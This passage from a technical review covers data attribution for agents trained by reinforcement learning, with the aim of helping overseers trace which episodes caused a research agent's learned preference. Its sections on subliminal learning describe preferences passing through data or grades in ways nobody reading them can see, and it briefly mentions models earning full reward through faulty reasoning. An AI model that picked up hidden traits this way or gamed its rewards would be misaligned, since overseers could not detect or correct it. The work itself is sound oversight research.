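3. The gap is therefore back at −0.1.

An estimate that left out the sampling effect would conclude that the early episode's influence was fading, when it was holding steady.

Computing Δ separately for every record would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues start from the gradient of the target and work backwards through the training steps once, scoring all the records along the way. Multiplying by S only requires products of vectors, so including the sampling effect adds little computation.

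The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, although several of the experiments used Adam. The researchers replaced PPO's hard limit on probability changes with a smooth penalty, because the hard limit creates sharp corners where a straight-line approximation fails.

### How accurate the scores are

Liu and colleagues tested their scores on two simulated bodies that learn to run, Ant and HalfCheetah. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records from two consecutive rounds of training. They removed each subset in turn, retrained 32 times with newly collected later data, and averaged the change in the target. They then repeated the whole test with three seeds. The linear datamodeling scores (LDS) were:

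| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF predicts the effect of removing data better than TracIn, but neither is accurate. An LDS of 0.19 corresponds to ranking two random subsets correctly about 56% of the time, and 0.22 to about 57%, by the same conversion used for GPT-2. TracIn's standard error on Ant was 0.10, so its score there is indistinguishable from chance.

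Because retraining noise hides the effects of most single records, the researchers measured those effects only in small tests. In FrozenLake, they estimated the effects over two rounds from 256 retraining runs, again collecting new data for the later round. The correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.54 for TracIn, 0.46 for RL-IF with only the optimisation effect and 0.69 for RL-IF with both effects. The first two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the evidence that the full version does better is only suggestive.

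### Why the sampling effect looked small

The sampling effect made no visible difference to the LDS on Ant and HalfCheetah, but Rege's theorems show that a replay effect, which ignores changes in later data, can have the wrong sign. Both results can be right because they concern different conditions.

The proven reversal relied on a later update large enough to overshoot, which requires the learning rate times the curvature to exceed 1. Liu and colleagues measured a maximum curvature of about 2,400 on Ant, 65 on HalfCheetah and 1.3 in FrozenLake. Multiplying these by the learning rates gives 0.24, 0.0065 and 0.0065, so there is no sign of overshooting, though the comparison is rough because Adam rescales the steps on Ant and HalfCheetah.

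FrozenLake's learning rate was 50 times that of the other two tasks, and its curvature was much lower. High curvature tends to shrink an early difference between two agents, and a low learning rate limits how much any new record can add to it. The researchers computed a ratio that combines these factors with how strongly the weights affect the agent's choices. This ratio was about 18,000 times as large in FrozenLake as in Ant, which is consistent with the sampling effect mattering in FrozenLake but not in Ant.

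Two rounds also give a preference little time to reinforce itself. Suppose that ablations always earn a grade of 1 and large runs always earn 0, and that the single-weight agent starts at p = 0.2 with group-relative advantages. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so on fixed data a small early difference in w neither grows nor shrinks. When each agent collects its own data, the one with the higher w runs more ablations and sees more of them succeed. With small steps and large groups, the difference between the agents changes in proportion to p(1 − p). It is 56% larger when p reaches 0.5, then shrinks to 30% of its original size by the time p reaches 0.95, because both agents have learned to prefer ablations. The sampling effect causes all of this change, but p barely moves over two consecutive rounds, so they would show almost none of it.

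Liu and colleagues do give a theoretical reason to expect a small sampling effect over longer periods. They prove an upper limit on the relative error from leaving it out, which grows slowly with the number of rounds H:

error ≤ eᵅ Hᵅ − 1

where α depends on the learning rate, the size of the gradients and the curvature. With α = 0.1, the limit is 18% for two rounds and 96% for 300. But the theorem assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/H, counting from the round that contains the record, so no single training schedule satisfies it for every record. If each round instead adds the same relative error ρ, their more general limit is (1 + ρ)ᴴ − 1. Even with ρ at 1%, that is about 2% after two rounds and 1,900% after 300. An upper limit that high doesn't show that the error is large, but it no longer guarantees that it's small.

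The choice of target also matters, and these experiments all used a stand-in for reward. In the two-round example from the previous section, both options always earn a reward of 1, so changing the agent's choices can't alter its expected reward. The first episode still raised the expected preference for ablations by five percentage points through the sampling effect, which a test based on reward would have missed. When two research methods work about equally well, the sampling effect could shape the agent's preference between them without showing up in its grades.

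Liu and colleagues themselves say that the sampling effect need not be small in general, and they leave open when it dominates.

### Filtering over several rounds

Liu and colleagues also built a filter, RINSE, on the scores that include only the optimisation effect. It trains the agent normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records from that period, and removes those with the most negative scores. It then returns to the weights from the start of the period and trains again on the remaining recorded data. The table compares it with the one-round filter from *A Snapshot of Influence*. All figures are percentages of what standard PPO needed to reach the same performance:

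| Task | Data, one-round filter | Data, RINSE | Time, one-round filter | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 110% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 58% | 45% | 75% | 64% |
| LunarLander | 53% | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 75% | 47% | 95% | 68% |
| Hopper | 72% | 64% | 95% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 133% | 116% |

RINSE needed 25% to 55% less data than standard PPO, and less than the one-round filter on every task. On Ant and FrozenLake, however, it took more time on average than standard PPO, though the difference on Ant was smaller than its standard error. The scoring and the second pass of training added 62% to 128% to the time for each round, so the agent had to learn much faster to make up for it.

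For a research agent, time spent computing gradients may matter less than time spent running experiments. If each experiment occupies a GPU for 25 minutes, a filter that halves the number of experiments could be worthwhile even if it doubles training time.

The gains also depend on the training set-up. *A Snapshot of Influence* reported that its filter cut the running time in FrozenLake by 31%. Liu and colleagues used a different variant of PPO in their comparison, and the same kind of filter increased that running time by a third.

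On the toxicity task with GPT-Neo, RINSE matched the best result of standard training more than three times as fast as standard training itself and more than twice as fast as the one-round filter. RINSE's period was only two rounds, and each step took about 1.5 times as long as in standard training. At the same level of toxicity, the filtered model's text was at least as fluent and varied as the standard model's, so the filtered model hadn't just learned to write nonsense.

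### Methods for training language models

Most other methods were designed for language models that learn to solve problems with checkable answers. They score different things:

| Method | Unit scored | Target | Data used for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-PPO | A whole response | Fit to answers that people preferred | The current round and a validation set |
| CROPI | A prompt | Performance on validation problems | Responses recorded beforehand |
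| DIEM | A sample in a batch | Reward on the same batch | The current batch |

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) addresses the problem that a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and earn full reward, which may also affect research agents. Its method, I-PPO, uses a validation set of problems with worked answers that people preferred, and computes the direction of weight change that would make those answers more probable. It then scores each response the model generates by how well the weight change from training on it aligns with that direction. I-PPO drops responses with negative scores and weights the others in proportion to their scores.

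Shu and colleagues compared I-PPO with standard PPO on several language models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, I-PPO raised the share of exactly correct answers by 5.7 to 12.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in several attempts by at most 2.8 points. The models trained with I-PPO therefore became more reliable mainly on problems they could already solve sometimes.

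Part of this gain may come from the validation set, whose worked answers guide every update in I-PPO but not in standard PPO. The larger problem for attribution is that the score measures whether an episode agrees with good reasoning, which an episode can do without teaching the agent anything about ablations. To trace the preference, evaluators would have to replace the validation answers with matched pairs of proposals, which would turn the method into a one-round TracIn score for the margin.

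*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) estimates the influence of prompts rather than single episodes. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer. Generating fresh responses to every candidate prompt would take too much computation, so the method scores prompts using responses recorded earlier. Its training procedure, CROPI, selects the most influential prompts at each stage. The paper reports that CROPI sped up training considerably while using much less data than training on the full set.

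For a research agent, CROPI would rank tasks. An overseer might learn that tasks about image models contributed most to the agent's progress, but not which experiments on those tasks mattered. Two attempts at the same task, such as a successful ablation and a successful large run, can push a preference in opposite directions, and a single score for the task can't separate their effects.

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning*, look at the shortest period of all, a single update. They define a sample's importance as the change in the batch's total reward if the update had left that sample out. Measuring this directly would take a separate update for every sample, so their method, DIEM, estimates it as

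importance of z = η × (gradient of z) · (gradient of the whole batch)

The training program has already computed these gradients. DIEM then gives more weight to samples with high importance, while keeping the overall size of the update the same. On reasoning tasks that combine images and text, DIEM improved the results of standard algorithms by about 1% to 6% and increased training time by 1.2%.

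Tan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the estimate's error, but both the bound and the estimate are proportional to the learning rate. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the error is small compared with the importance DIEM is meant to measure, even when the learning rate is small.

DIEM uses essentially the same formula that gave episode C a negative score in the table above. A sample gets a high score if it pushes the same way as its batch. This suits training if the batch is mostly right, but it works against an overseer who wants to find the unusual episode that first changed the agent's direction, because that episode would have pushed a different way from the rest of its batch at the time.

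### Filtering and naming

The filtering results are good evidence that the scores contain useful information on average, since random filtering made training worse. But filtering can succeed even when the scores are very inaccurate. On Ant, the LDS of TracIn was no better than chance, yet filtering with TracIn matched the performance of standard PPO with 14% less data. On HalfCheetah, the LDS was 0.14 and filtering reduced the data needed by 42%. TracIn may be more accurate within the single round where the filter uses it than over the two rounds of the LDS test, but these reductions are still weak evidence of how well the scores trace longer-term effects.

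A simple calculation shows why filtering can work even when influence scores are inaccurate. Suppose influence scores and true effects are each normally distributed around zero, with a correlation of 0.2, which is close to the LDS of RL-IF. If effects are additive and retraining introduces no noise, the LDS on random subsets is about the same as the correlation for individual items. Retraining noise lowers the measured LDS, so the real correlation could be higher.

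The tenth of the records with the lowest scores, 410 out of 4,096, are harmful on average, by about 0.35 standard deviations, although about 36% of them helped the agent. Removing these helpful records along with the rest doesn't matter much for training, because the errors largely cancel in the sum. Removing all 410 eliminates a net harm of about 144 standard deviations, while the effects of 410 random records would typically add up to about 20 in either direction.

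This averaging doesn't help identify the episode behind a preference. Under the same assumptions, the highest-scoring episode in a log of 10,000 has only about a 6% chance of being among the 1% with the largest true effects. That is six times better than picking at random, but far too unreliable for identifying the cause of a preference.

RL-IF achieved a correlation of 0.69 for individual records in FrozenLake, which would make the chance about 68%. Scores that accurate could support a claim about one episode, at least as a strong lead. However, FrozenLake has only 16 squares and four possible moves, and the test covered two rounds. None of these studies reports a comparable measurement for a language model or for an agent that designs experiments.

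The real effects may also be spread less evenly than in a normal distribution. If one episode had an effect 50 times as large as any other, even a poor method might find it. Nautiyal's planted behaviour was an easy case of this kind, because a known set of specially rewarded rollouts had produced it. A preference that builds up over hundreds of ordinary experiments would be much harder to trace to any one of them.

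Scores for groups of episodes lie between the two uses. If the log contains 200 crashed large runs, their average score is far more reliable than any single score, provided that the errors differ from episode to episode. But one-round scores for early crashes share an error, because they leave out how each crash steered the agent away from later large runs. Averaging over 200 crashes would make the estimate more precise without reducing this shared error.

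## How an agent's own episodes differ from human text as training data

Attribution is in some ways easier with an agent's log of its own experiments than with human text, because the log is complete and developers can repeat the experiments. It is harder in other ways, because the episodes resemble one another, affect one another's grades and may not show what the agent learned from them.

### What the log makes possible

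Human text rarely records what else its author tried or how well it worked. An agent's log can include the proposal, code, result, grade and advantage of every episode, along with the training round that used it. The log also includes failures, which can account for much of a preference but are often left out of researchers' papers.

Once checkpoints have shown when the preference formed, evaluators can use the episodes' dates to narrow the search and their grades to narrow it further. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) points out that a group of attempts with identical rewards gives group-relative training no useful advantages. Evaluators can therefore set the direct influence of such groups to about zero without computing a gradient.

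Developers can also rerun an experiment. Under the time limit Si and colleagues set in their pretraining setting, rerunning 20 suspicious crashes would take at most 67 GPU-hours. If 15 finished once the disk had free space, the agent had mostly learned from an equipment fault. Rerunning tests whether the grades were fair, but not whether the episodes caused the preference.

### Near-identical episodes

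An agent tends to repeat what worked, so its log fills up with similar episodes. The model that Si and colleagues trained settled on two simple ideas, and it also got the same prompt throughout each run.

Removing one of many near-copies changes little. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives an extreme example, with a classifier trained on a few clusters of points. Removing one point from a cluster with other members did not move the decision boundary, so the leave-one-out effect was exactly zero. Only a point that formed a cluster by itself had any effect.

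The single-weight agent shows a milder version. Suppose w starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent's log contains 50 successful ablations, each with an advantage of +1. Training on them raises w to about 1.5 and the probability of choosing an ablation to 82%. The first episode adds 0.05 and the last only 0.018, because by then the agent already favours ablations. But the episodes are interchangeable, so leaving out any one lowers the final w by the same 0.018. The 50 leave-one-out effects add up to 0.9, although removing all 50 episodes would lower w by 1.5.

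TracIn scores add up to about 1.5, but they give the first copy almost three times the credit of the last. In the clustered example, Shapley values, which average an item's contribution over all possible subsets of the data, were smaller for points in larger clusters and largest for the lone point. A ranking of single episodes by Shapley value could therefore put one odd experiment above each of the 50 ablations.

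Evaluators should therefore score the cluster as a unit. Adding up its members' influence scores is a start, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a correction:

removal effect of a group ≈ ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ

where δ is the estimated change in the weights from removing the group, and H_f is the Hessian of the target function, not of the training loss. Multiplying out the second term gives one product for every pair of episodes. For near-copies these products are similar, so the correction grows with the square of the group's size.

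For example, suppose removing a cluster lowers w from 1.39 to 0, so the probability p of an ablation falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If p is the target, the first term alone predicts a fall of 0.22. With the correction, the predicted fall is 0.31, close to the true 0.30.

The correction helps less with the log-odds target recommended earlier. In the single-weight agent, the log-odds equal w, so H_f is zero and the second term vanishes. The leave-one-out effects of the 50 ablations still don't add up to the effect of removing all 50, because the remaining copies make up for a missing one and the pairwise term corrects only for curvature in the target.

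Evaluators also learn little from very large clusters. When two ideas make up nearly a whole round, removing them leaves almost nothing to train on, so the result shows little more than that training had an effect.

### Grades that depend on the group

For ordinary text, the loss on a passage depends on that passage and the current weights. In GRPO, an episode's advantage also depends on the other attempts in its group. The version introduced earlier subtracts the group's average grade from the episode's grade, and the usual version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's grades.

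If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If all four attempts had earned 0, every advantage would be zero and there would be no update.

An influence score based on the success's own gradient misses this, because it holds the other three advantages fixed. Suppose the single-weight agent is at p = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the success was an ablation:

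| The three failures were | Push on w from the success | Push on w from the failures | Change in w if the success had earned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs | +0.087 | +0.087 | −0.173 |
| Ablations | +0.087 | −0.087 | 0 |

When the failures were large runs, the success's direct effect is only half of its real effect. When the failures were ablations, the success has no real effect, but its score is still nonzero.

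Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the general formula for rewards with only two values. In a group with n⁺ successes and n⁻ failures,

advantage of a success = √(n⁻/n⁺)

advantage of a failure = −√(n⁺/n⁻)

A single success among 16 attempts has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 in a group where half succeed. The formula uses only the counts, so a lucky guess gets as much weight as careful reasoning. Random guessing on a question with four possible answers would succeed in four of 16 attempts on average. In research, an experiment could similarly succeed by chance on a small test set and then change the agent more than any well-founded result, though rerunning the experiment would often show that the success was luck.

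A wrong grade also changes the advantages of the episodes around it. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation hides the size of an abnormal reward but spreads its effect over the whole group. The four episodes from the first worked example show how. Suppose a bug records episode A's grade as 8.0 instead of 0.8:

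| Episode | Advantage with the correct grade | Advantage with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| A: ablation | +0.93 | +1.73 |
| B: ablation | +0.19 | −0.54 |
| C: large run | +0.56 | −0.50 |
| D: large run, crashed | −1.67 | −0.69 |

A's own advantage has less than doubled, but training on C, a successful large run, now makes the agent less likely to choose large runs. Influence scores would attribute a preference for ablations partly to C, and an overseer who opened C's record would find nothing wrong with it. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by keeping each group's grades together and recomputing all of the group's advantages whenever they remove or regrade an episode.

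### One decision in a long episode

GRPO gives every step of an episode the same advantage, which *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) calls too coarse. If a typo crashes a large run and the agent gets a low grade, training makes the agent less likely to repeat the typo and also less likely to choose a large run. The episode did push the agent away from large runs, so an influence score that traces a preference for ablations to it would be right, even though the typo caused the low grade.

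Episode length can make the mismatch worse. The GRPO formula that Wang, Basu and colleagues use divides each attempt's loss by its number of tokens. The choice of experiment made up 0.4% of the 50,000-token episode in the earlier example, but it would make up 4% of a run that crashes after 5,000 tokens. If the advantages are equal in size, the choice gets ten times as much weight in the loss from the crashed run. Other versions of GRPO weight every token in the batch equally, so evaluators need to know which formula the developers used.

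Researchers have tried to give credit to individual steps, mainly to improve training. GiGPO compares the results of different actions the agent took in the same situation. This works only if situations recur, and two research episodes may never reach exactly the same state. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) notes that step-level estimates can also be unreliable because the outcome depends on what the agent did afterwards. Its method relies less on a step's estimate when later randomness explains most of the variation in outcomes.

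A more direct approach is to rerun the rest of the episode. The method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks points within an episode and runs fresh continuations from them. Developers of a research agent could return to the moment just after it chose a large run and continue from there eight times. If six of the eight continuations succeeded, the choice was probably sound. Restarting from that moment requires saved files and software as well as text, and each continuation uses as many resources as an experiment.

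### Subliminal learning

An overseer who reads the top-ranked episodes is hoping to recognise the cause of the preference. Subliminal learning is a case where nobody could. Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025 that a language model can pick up another model's preference from data that have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely follow:

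1. A system prompt instructs a "teacher" model to love cats, for example.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers.
3. The researchers train a "student", a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of these answers. The student never sees the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

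The student then names cats more often. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in an open-weight Qwen model it appeared for only four animals. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the teacher and student had to share a base model. The same paper summarises later work that traced most of the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

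The effect is real but depends on how the model is trained and tested. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Their rank limits how complex a change they can learn. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Leaving out the default system prompt during testing cut the rank-32 figure to 12.9%. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

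Other studies suggest that the effect is not limited to one set-up. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that preferences can pass between different base models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that when each model in a series was trained on data from the one before, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. Some preferences might therefore carry over without appearing in the text when developers train a new agent on an old agent's log. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a student sometimes acquires a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's, so a narrow test could miss it.

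### Searching for the responsible samples

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested whether attribution could find the numbers responsible for subliminal learning. They trained three models, with about 1, 3 and 7 billion weights, to prefer three different animals each. They scored the training data with EK-FAC, plain gradient similarity, and a contrastive version that subtracts the average similarity for 16 other animals. Then they trained new students on each tenth of the ranked data and asked each student for its favourite animal 200 times. They repeated everything with ten seeds.

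EK-FAC worked well for dogs in the Qwen model. The top-scoring 30% of samples produced the whole effect, as did the top-scoring 10% of individual tokens. The ranking was much less informative for elephants in the same model.

The researchers measured success by the gap between students trained on the top and bottom tenths of the data. A gap of 1 equals the full effect of training on all the data. For individual tokens, EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in every setting. For whole samples, its score was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine settings. Both versions of gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

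The researchers suggest that whole samples did worse because only a few tokens carry the signal, and averaging over a sample dilutes it. These samples contained at most ten numbers each, while a research episode may contain 50,000 tokens. If a research preference arose in this way, a single score per episode might well hide the few tokens responsible. Evaluators would do better to rank individual tokens and then look up the episodes they came from.

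The contrastive version's poor result suggests that the matched-pair target may also do poorly, since it relies on a similar subtraction. This is only indirect evidence, because the contrastive version also left out EK-FAC's curvature correction.

When the researchers filtered tokens, selecting them by divergence usually worked better than using any attribution method. But finding divergence tokens requires comparison teachers with other preferences, which someone investigating an unexpected preference wouldn't already have.

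### Preferences that enter through the grades

In these experiments the student imitates a teacher's text. A research agent trained by reinforcement learning produces its own text, so another model's preference could reach it only through the grades. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that a preference can be passed on this way.

The student models, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion weights, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. Each student's judge was a copy of its base model that the researchers had prompted or trained to favor one animal. The judge graded each list by the probability it assigned to that list. After 80 steps of GRPO, the researchers compared each student with one whose judge favored a different animal, using the difference in log-probability between the two animals' names.

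Of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, list type and animals, 17 showed a shift towards the judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate, and one more came close. The shifts were small, typically changing the ratio between the probabilities of the two names by about 7%. The student's actual answers seemed to change in only two of the 12 combinations where the researchers sampled them, and those changes could be due to chance.

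In two combinations, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the grades on which the two judges disagreed. The shift disappeared, although training changed the students as much as before. This is good evidence that the grades carried the preference. They detected no transfer with judges built on a different family of models or on larger models.

The study also supports computing gradients at checkpoints saved during training. Kim and Choi describe each update with the same product of advantage and gradients as TracIn. Using gradients from the starting model, they could not predict which training runs would shift most. Using gradients from saved checkpoints and the actual changes in the weights, they got the direction of the shift right in 59 of 60 intervals. This result concerns the total change over an interval and doesn't test how much any one sample contributed.

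When an agent's grade is a measured loss, a judge's preferences can have little influence on it. The risk of bias is greater if a language model predicts or writes the grades, as in the system that Lin and colleagues built. Reading the episodes would not reveal this bias, because it would consist of slightly higher grades for some kinds of attempts. Developers can check for it by having another model regrade the logged episodes, recomputing the advantages and seeing whether the differences favour one kind of experiment.

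### Learning on one problem that changes another

Episodes on one kind of task can also change what the agent does on another. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained three language models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They tested how often each model solved a problem in a single attempt, and how often it did so at least once in 256 attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the percentages were:

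| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 | 24.0 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6 | 29.4 | 66.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3 | 15.8 | 49.3 | 50.7 |

All three models became more reliable, but the two Qwen models could no longer solve some problems that they had occasionally solved before. To find out why, the researchers collected correct solutions from the original model and measured how each update changed the probability of those solutions. Training on some problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to others, which the researchers call negative interference. Later updates also changed the model's behaviour on outside problems more than earlier ones did, a sign that the gradients of different problems were becoming alike.

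One result closely resembles a research preference. The Qwen models could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, and the models gradually stopped using code. This preference carried over to Minerva, even though code had been the more accurate method there at the start.

This is another reason for an overseer to score all episodes, not just those that resemble the test tasks. If gradients become more alike as training goes on, late episodes on very different tasks may get similar scores, which would make the ranking less informative.

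The evidence that interference caused the decline is less direct. The two were only correlated across pairs of checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a training method that skips problems whose most probable answer is already correct and penalises forgetting. It raised the 7-billion-weight model's result for 256 attempts on Minerva to 71.7%, above the original model's. But the method makes both changes at once, so this result doesn't show which one helped.

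### Tendencies the agent already had

An agent can learn only from the experiments it tries, and what it tries at first depends on its earlier training. Its episodes may therefore strengthen a preference that came from that earlier training.

This can happen even if two methods are equally good. Suppose an agent chooses an ablation with probability 0.6, a large run with probability 0.1 and a parameter sweep with probability 0.3. Ablations and large runs always earn 1 and sweeps always earn 0. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are +0.3 for the first two and −0.7 for sweeps. In a policy with one adjustable score per option, the expected push on each score is the learning rate times the option's probability times its advantage. With a learning rate of 1:

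| Option | Probability before | Push on its score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.600 | +0.18 | 0.675 |
| Large run | 0.100 | +0.03 | 0.097 |
| Parameter sweep | 0.300 | −0.21 | 0.228 |

The odds that the agent chooses an ablation over a large run rise from 6:1 to about 7:1, and large runs become slightly rarer even though they never fail. Attribution would correctly credit the successful ablations, but the agent had so many of them only because it already favoured ablations. Nguyen and colleagues give the same explanation for why their models converged on solutions that were already probable under the original model.

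*Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises two other results that support the same conclusion. Yue and colleagues found that original models often catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts, which suggests that the original models were already capable of the successful behaviours. Zhao and colleagues found that varying the pretraining data changed which behaviours reinforcement learning later amplified. Their result is stronger evidence about where the behaviours come from, because they changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

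Some apparent amplification comes from the mix of tasks. In controlled experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to use whichever strategy suited each problem. When up to 90% of the training problems suited one strategy, the model used that strategy in about the same share of its answers. A research agent could run more ablations just because more of its tasks call for them. Matched pairs on a fixed set of tasks would keep this effect from being mistaken for a preference.

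There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can create new behaviour. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which long training, or tasks that require combining skills, led to behaviours that the original model did not produce even in a very large number of attempts. The paper cautions that it is usually unclear whether a new behaviour was absent before, rare, or already in the pretraining data.

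This dispute matters less for a preference between ablations and large runs, because the starting model can already propose both. The main question is whether the preference came from the rewards or from the model's starting tendency. In the run by Si and colleagues, the rewards and the starting tendency could both have contributed, since the two winning ideas were already common at the start and more complicated ones tended to fail.

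Developers could separate the two by changing the starting tendency. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does this by fine-tuning a model to make a target behaviour more common or almost impossible before reinforcement learning begins. Developers could train one copy of the agent that initially favours ablations and another that initially favours large runs, using the same tasks and grader. If both end up preferring ablations, the rewards determined the preference, and developers should look for the cause in the agent's episodes. If each keeps its initial preference, the episodes only amplified it, and developers should search the earlier training data, for which the multi-stage influence scores described above are better suited.

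## Testing an attribution by removing episodes and retraining

If a ranking of influential episodes is correct, an agent trained without the top-ranked episodes should have a weaker preference. Developers can test this by retraining the agent without them and measuring the target function f. A few research groups have done this, or something close to it, with agents that play games, control simulated robots or drive simulated cars.

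### What a removal test needs

Suppose removing the 100 top-ranked episodes lowers the second invented agent's margin from 1.5 to 0.7, a fall of 0.8. Part of that fall may come from training on less data, so developers should also retrain with 100 random episodes removed instead. If that lowers the margin to 1.4, a fall of 0.1, the remaining 0.7 is due to which episodes were removed. Each margin should be an average over several seeds, since changing the seed can change the margin. In the OLMo 2 study and in Nautiyal's, removing the suspected data changed the behaviour more than removing random data did.

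Developers should also check whether the retrained agent has become worse overall. An agent that no longer understands its tasks may choose almost at random, which would bring f towards zero without revealing anything about the preference. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, make a similar point about agents with several goals. If leaving out a behaviour lowers an agent's results on every goal, the remaining data may just be poor. If results improve on one goal and worsen on another, the behaviour probably affected how the agent balanced the two.

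A negative result is harder to interpret. If the margin stays at 1.5, near-copies of the removed episodes may have kept it there.

### Retraining without a cluster of runs

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, tested removal on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded runs and never acts during training. They used 60 runs from a grid world, 717 from the Atari game Seaquest and 1,000 from HalfCheetah, the simulated running body. Their method has five steps:

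1. A sequence model turns each run, or each short piece of a longer run, into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar lists. It found 10 clusters in the grid world, 8 in Seaquest and 10 in HalfCheetah, including "falling into the lava" and "filling in oxygen".
3. Another list of numbers summarises the whole dataset, and one more summarises what remains after removing each cluster.
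4. The researchers train a new agent without each cluster, with the same starting weights and settings.
5. For a given decision, they find the clusters whose removal changes the action most. If several tie, they choose the one whose removal changes the summary of the dataset least.

In the grid world, the retrained agents chose a different action from the original agent in only 2% to 14% of situations, and three clusters received all the attributions. In Seaquest, every retrained agent chose a different action in about 90% or more of situations. If all different actions count as equally distant, nearly all the clusters tie in Seaquest, so the summary of the dataset determines the attribution. Consistent with this, the two clusters whose removal changed the summary least received 31% and 26% of the attributions, while the three whose removal changed it most received 3% to 5% each.

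The Seaquest results also don't include an agent trained with a random set of runs removed, or one trained on all the runs with a new seed. Either might have disagreed with the original agent just as often. If so, the 90% would reflect the instability of training, not the importance of any cluster.

Deshmukh and colleagues state that the original agent's estimated return matches or exceeds those of the retrained agents, but their Seaquest figures do not fully support this. The estimate was 86.0 for the original agent, and 87.3 and 89.2 for agents retrained without one or the other of the two clusters that received the most attributions. Removing a cluster that received only 3% of attributions cut the estimate to 3.0. A cluster can therefore matter greatly for performance even if the method rarely attributes decisions to it.

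The researchers also asked ten people which recorded run best explained an action in the grid world. In 70% of cases, the participants chose a run that the method had selected. This measures whether an explanation looks plausible, not whether it identifies a cause.

*'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, 2024) found that three of the four main claims held only partly, and could not support the fourth, which was based on the human study. The claim about estimated returns failed on another Atari game, Q*Bert. Each cluster's share of attributions also varied widely over five seeds, so an overseer who ran the method once might blame the wrong cluster.

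### Switching off part of the network

Retraining once per group takes a lot of compute when there are many groups. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* by choosing in advance, for each group, a part of the network that does not learn from it. Their agents store every step of their experience in a buffer and repeatedly train on samples from it.

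The method, PIToD, builds the agent from 20 small networks. Each group of 5,000 consecutive steps gets a random mask that switches on about half of them, and training on that group updates only those. To estimate the effect of removing the group, the program switches them off and runs the agent on the others:

influence of group = performance of the networks that did not train on it − performance of the whole agent

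The researchers used groups of steps because the influence of a single step was negligible. On Humanoid, a simulated walking body, the method took about one day, while they estimated that retraining without each group in turn would have taken 462 days.

They checked the estimates by the sign of each group's influence on itself, and never compared them with actual retraining. Networks that trained on a group should fit that group better than networks that did not. The sign was right for over 90% of experiences when the target was the accuracy of predicted rewards, and for over 70% to over 90%, depending on the task, when the target was the choice of actions. This is a weak test, because a method could pass it and still misjudge how a group affects the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

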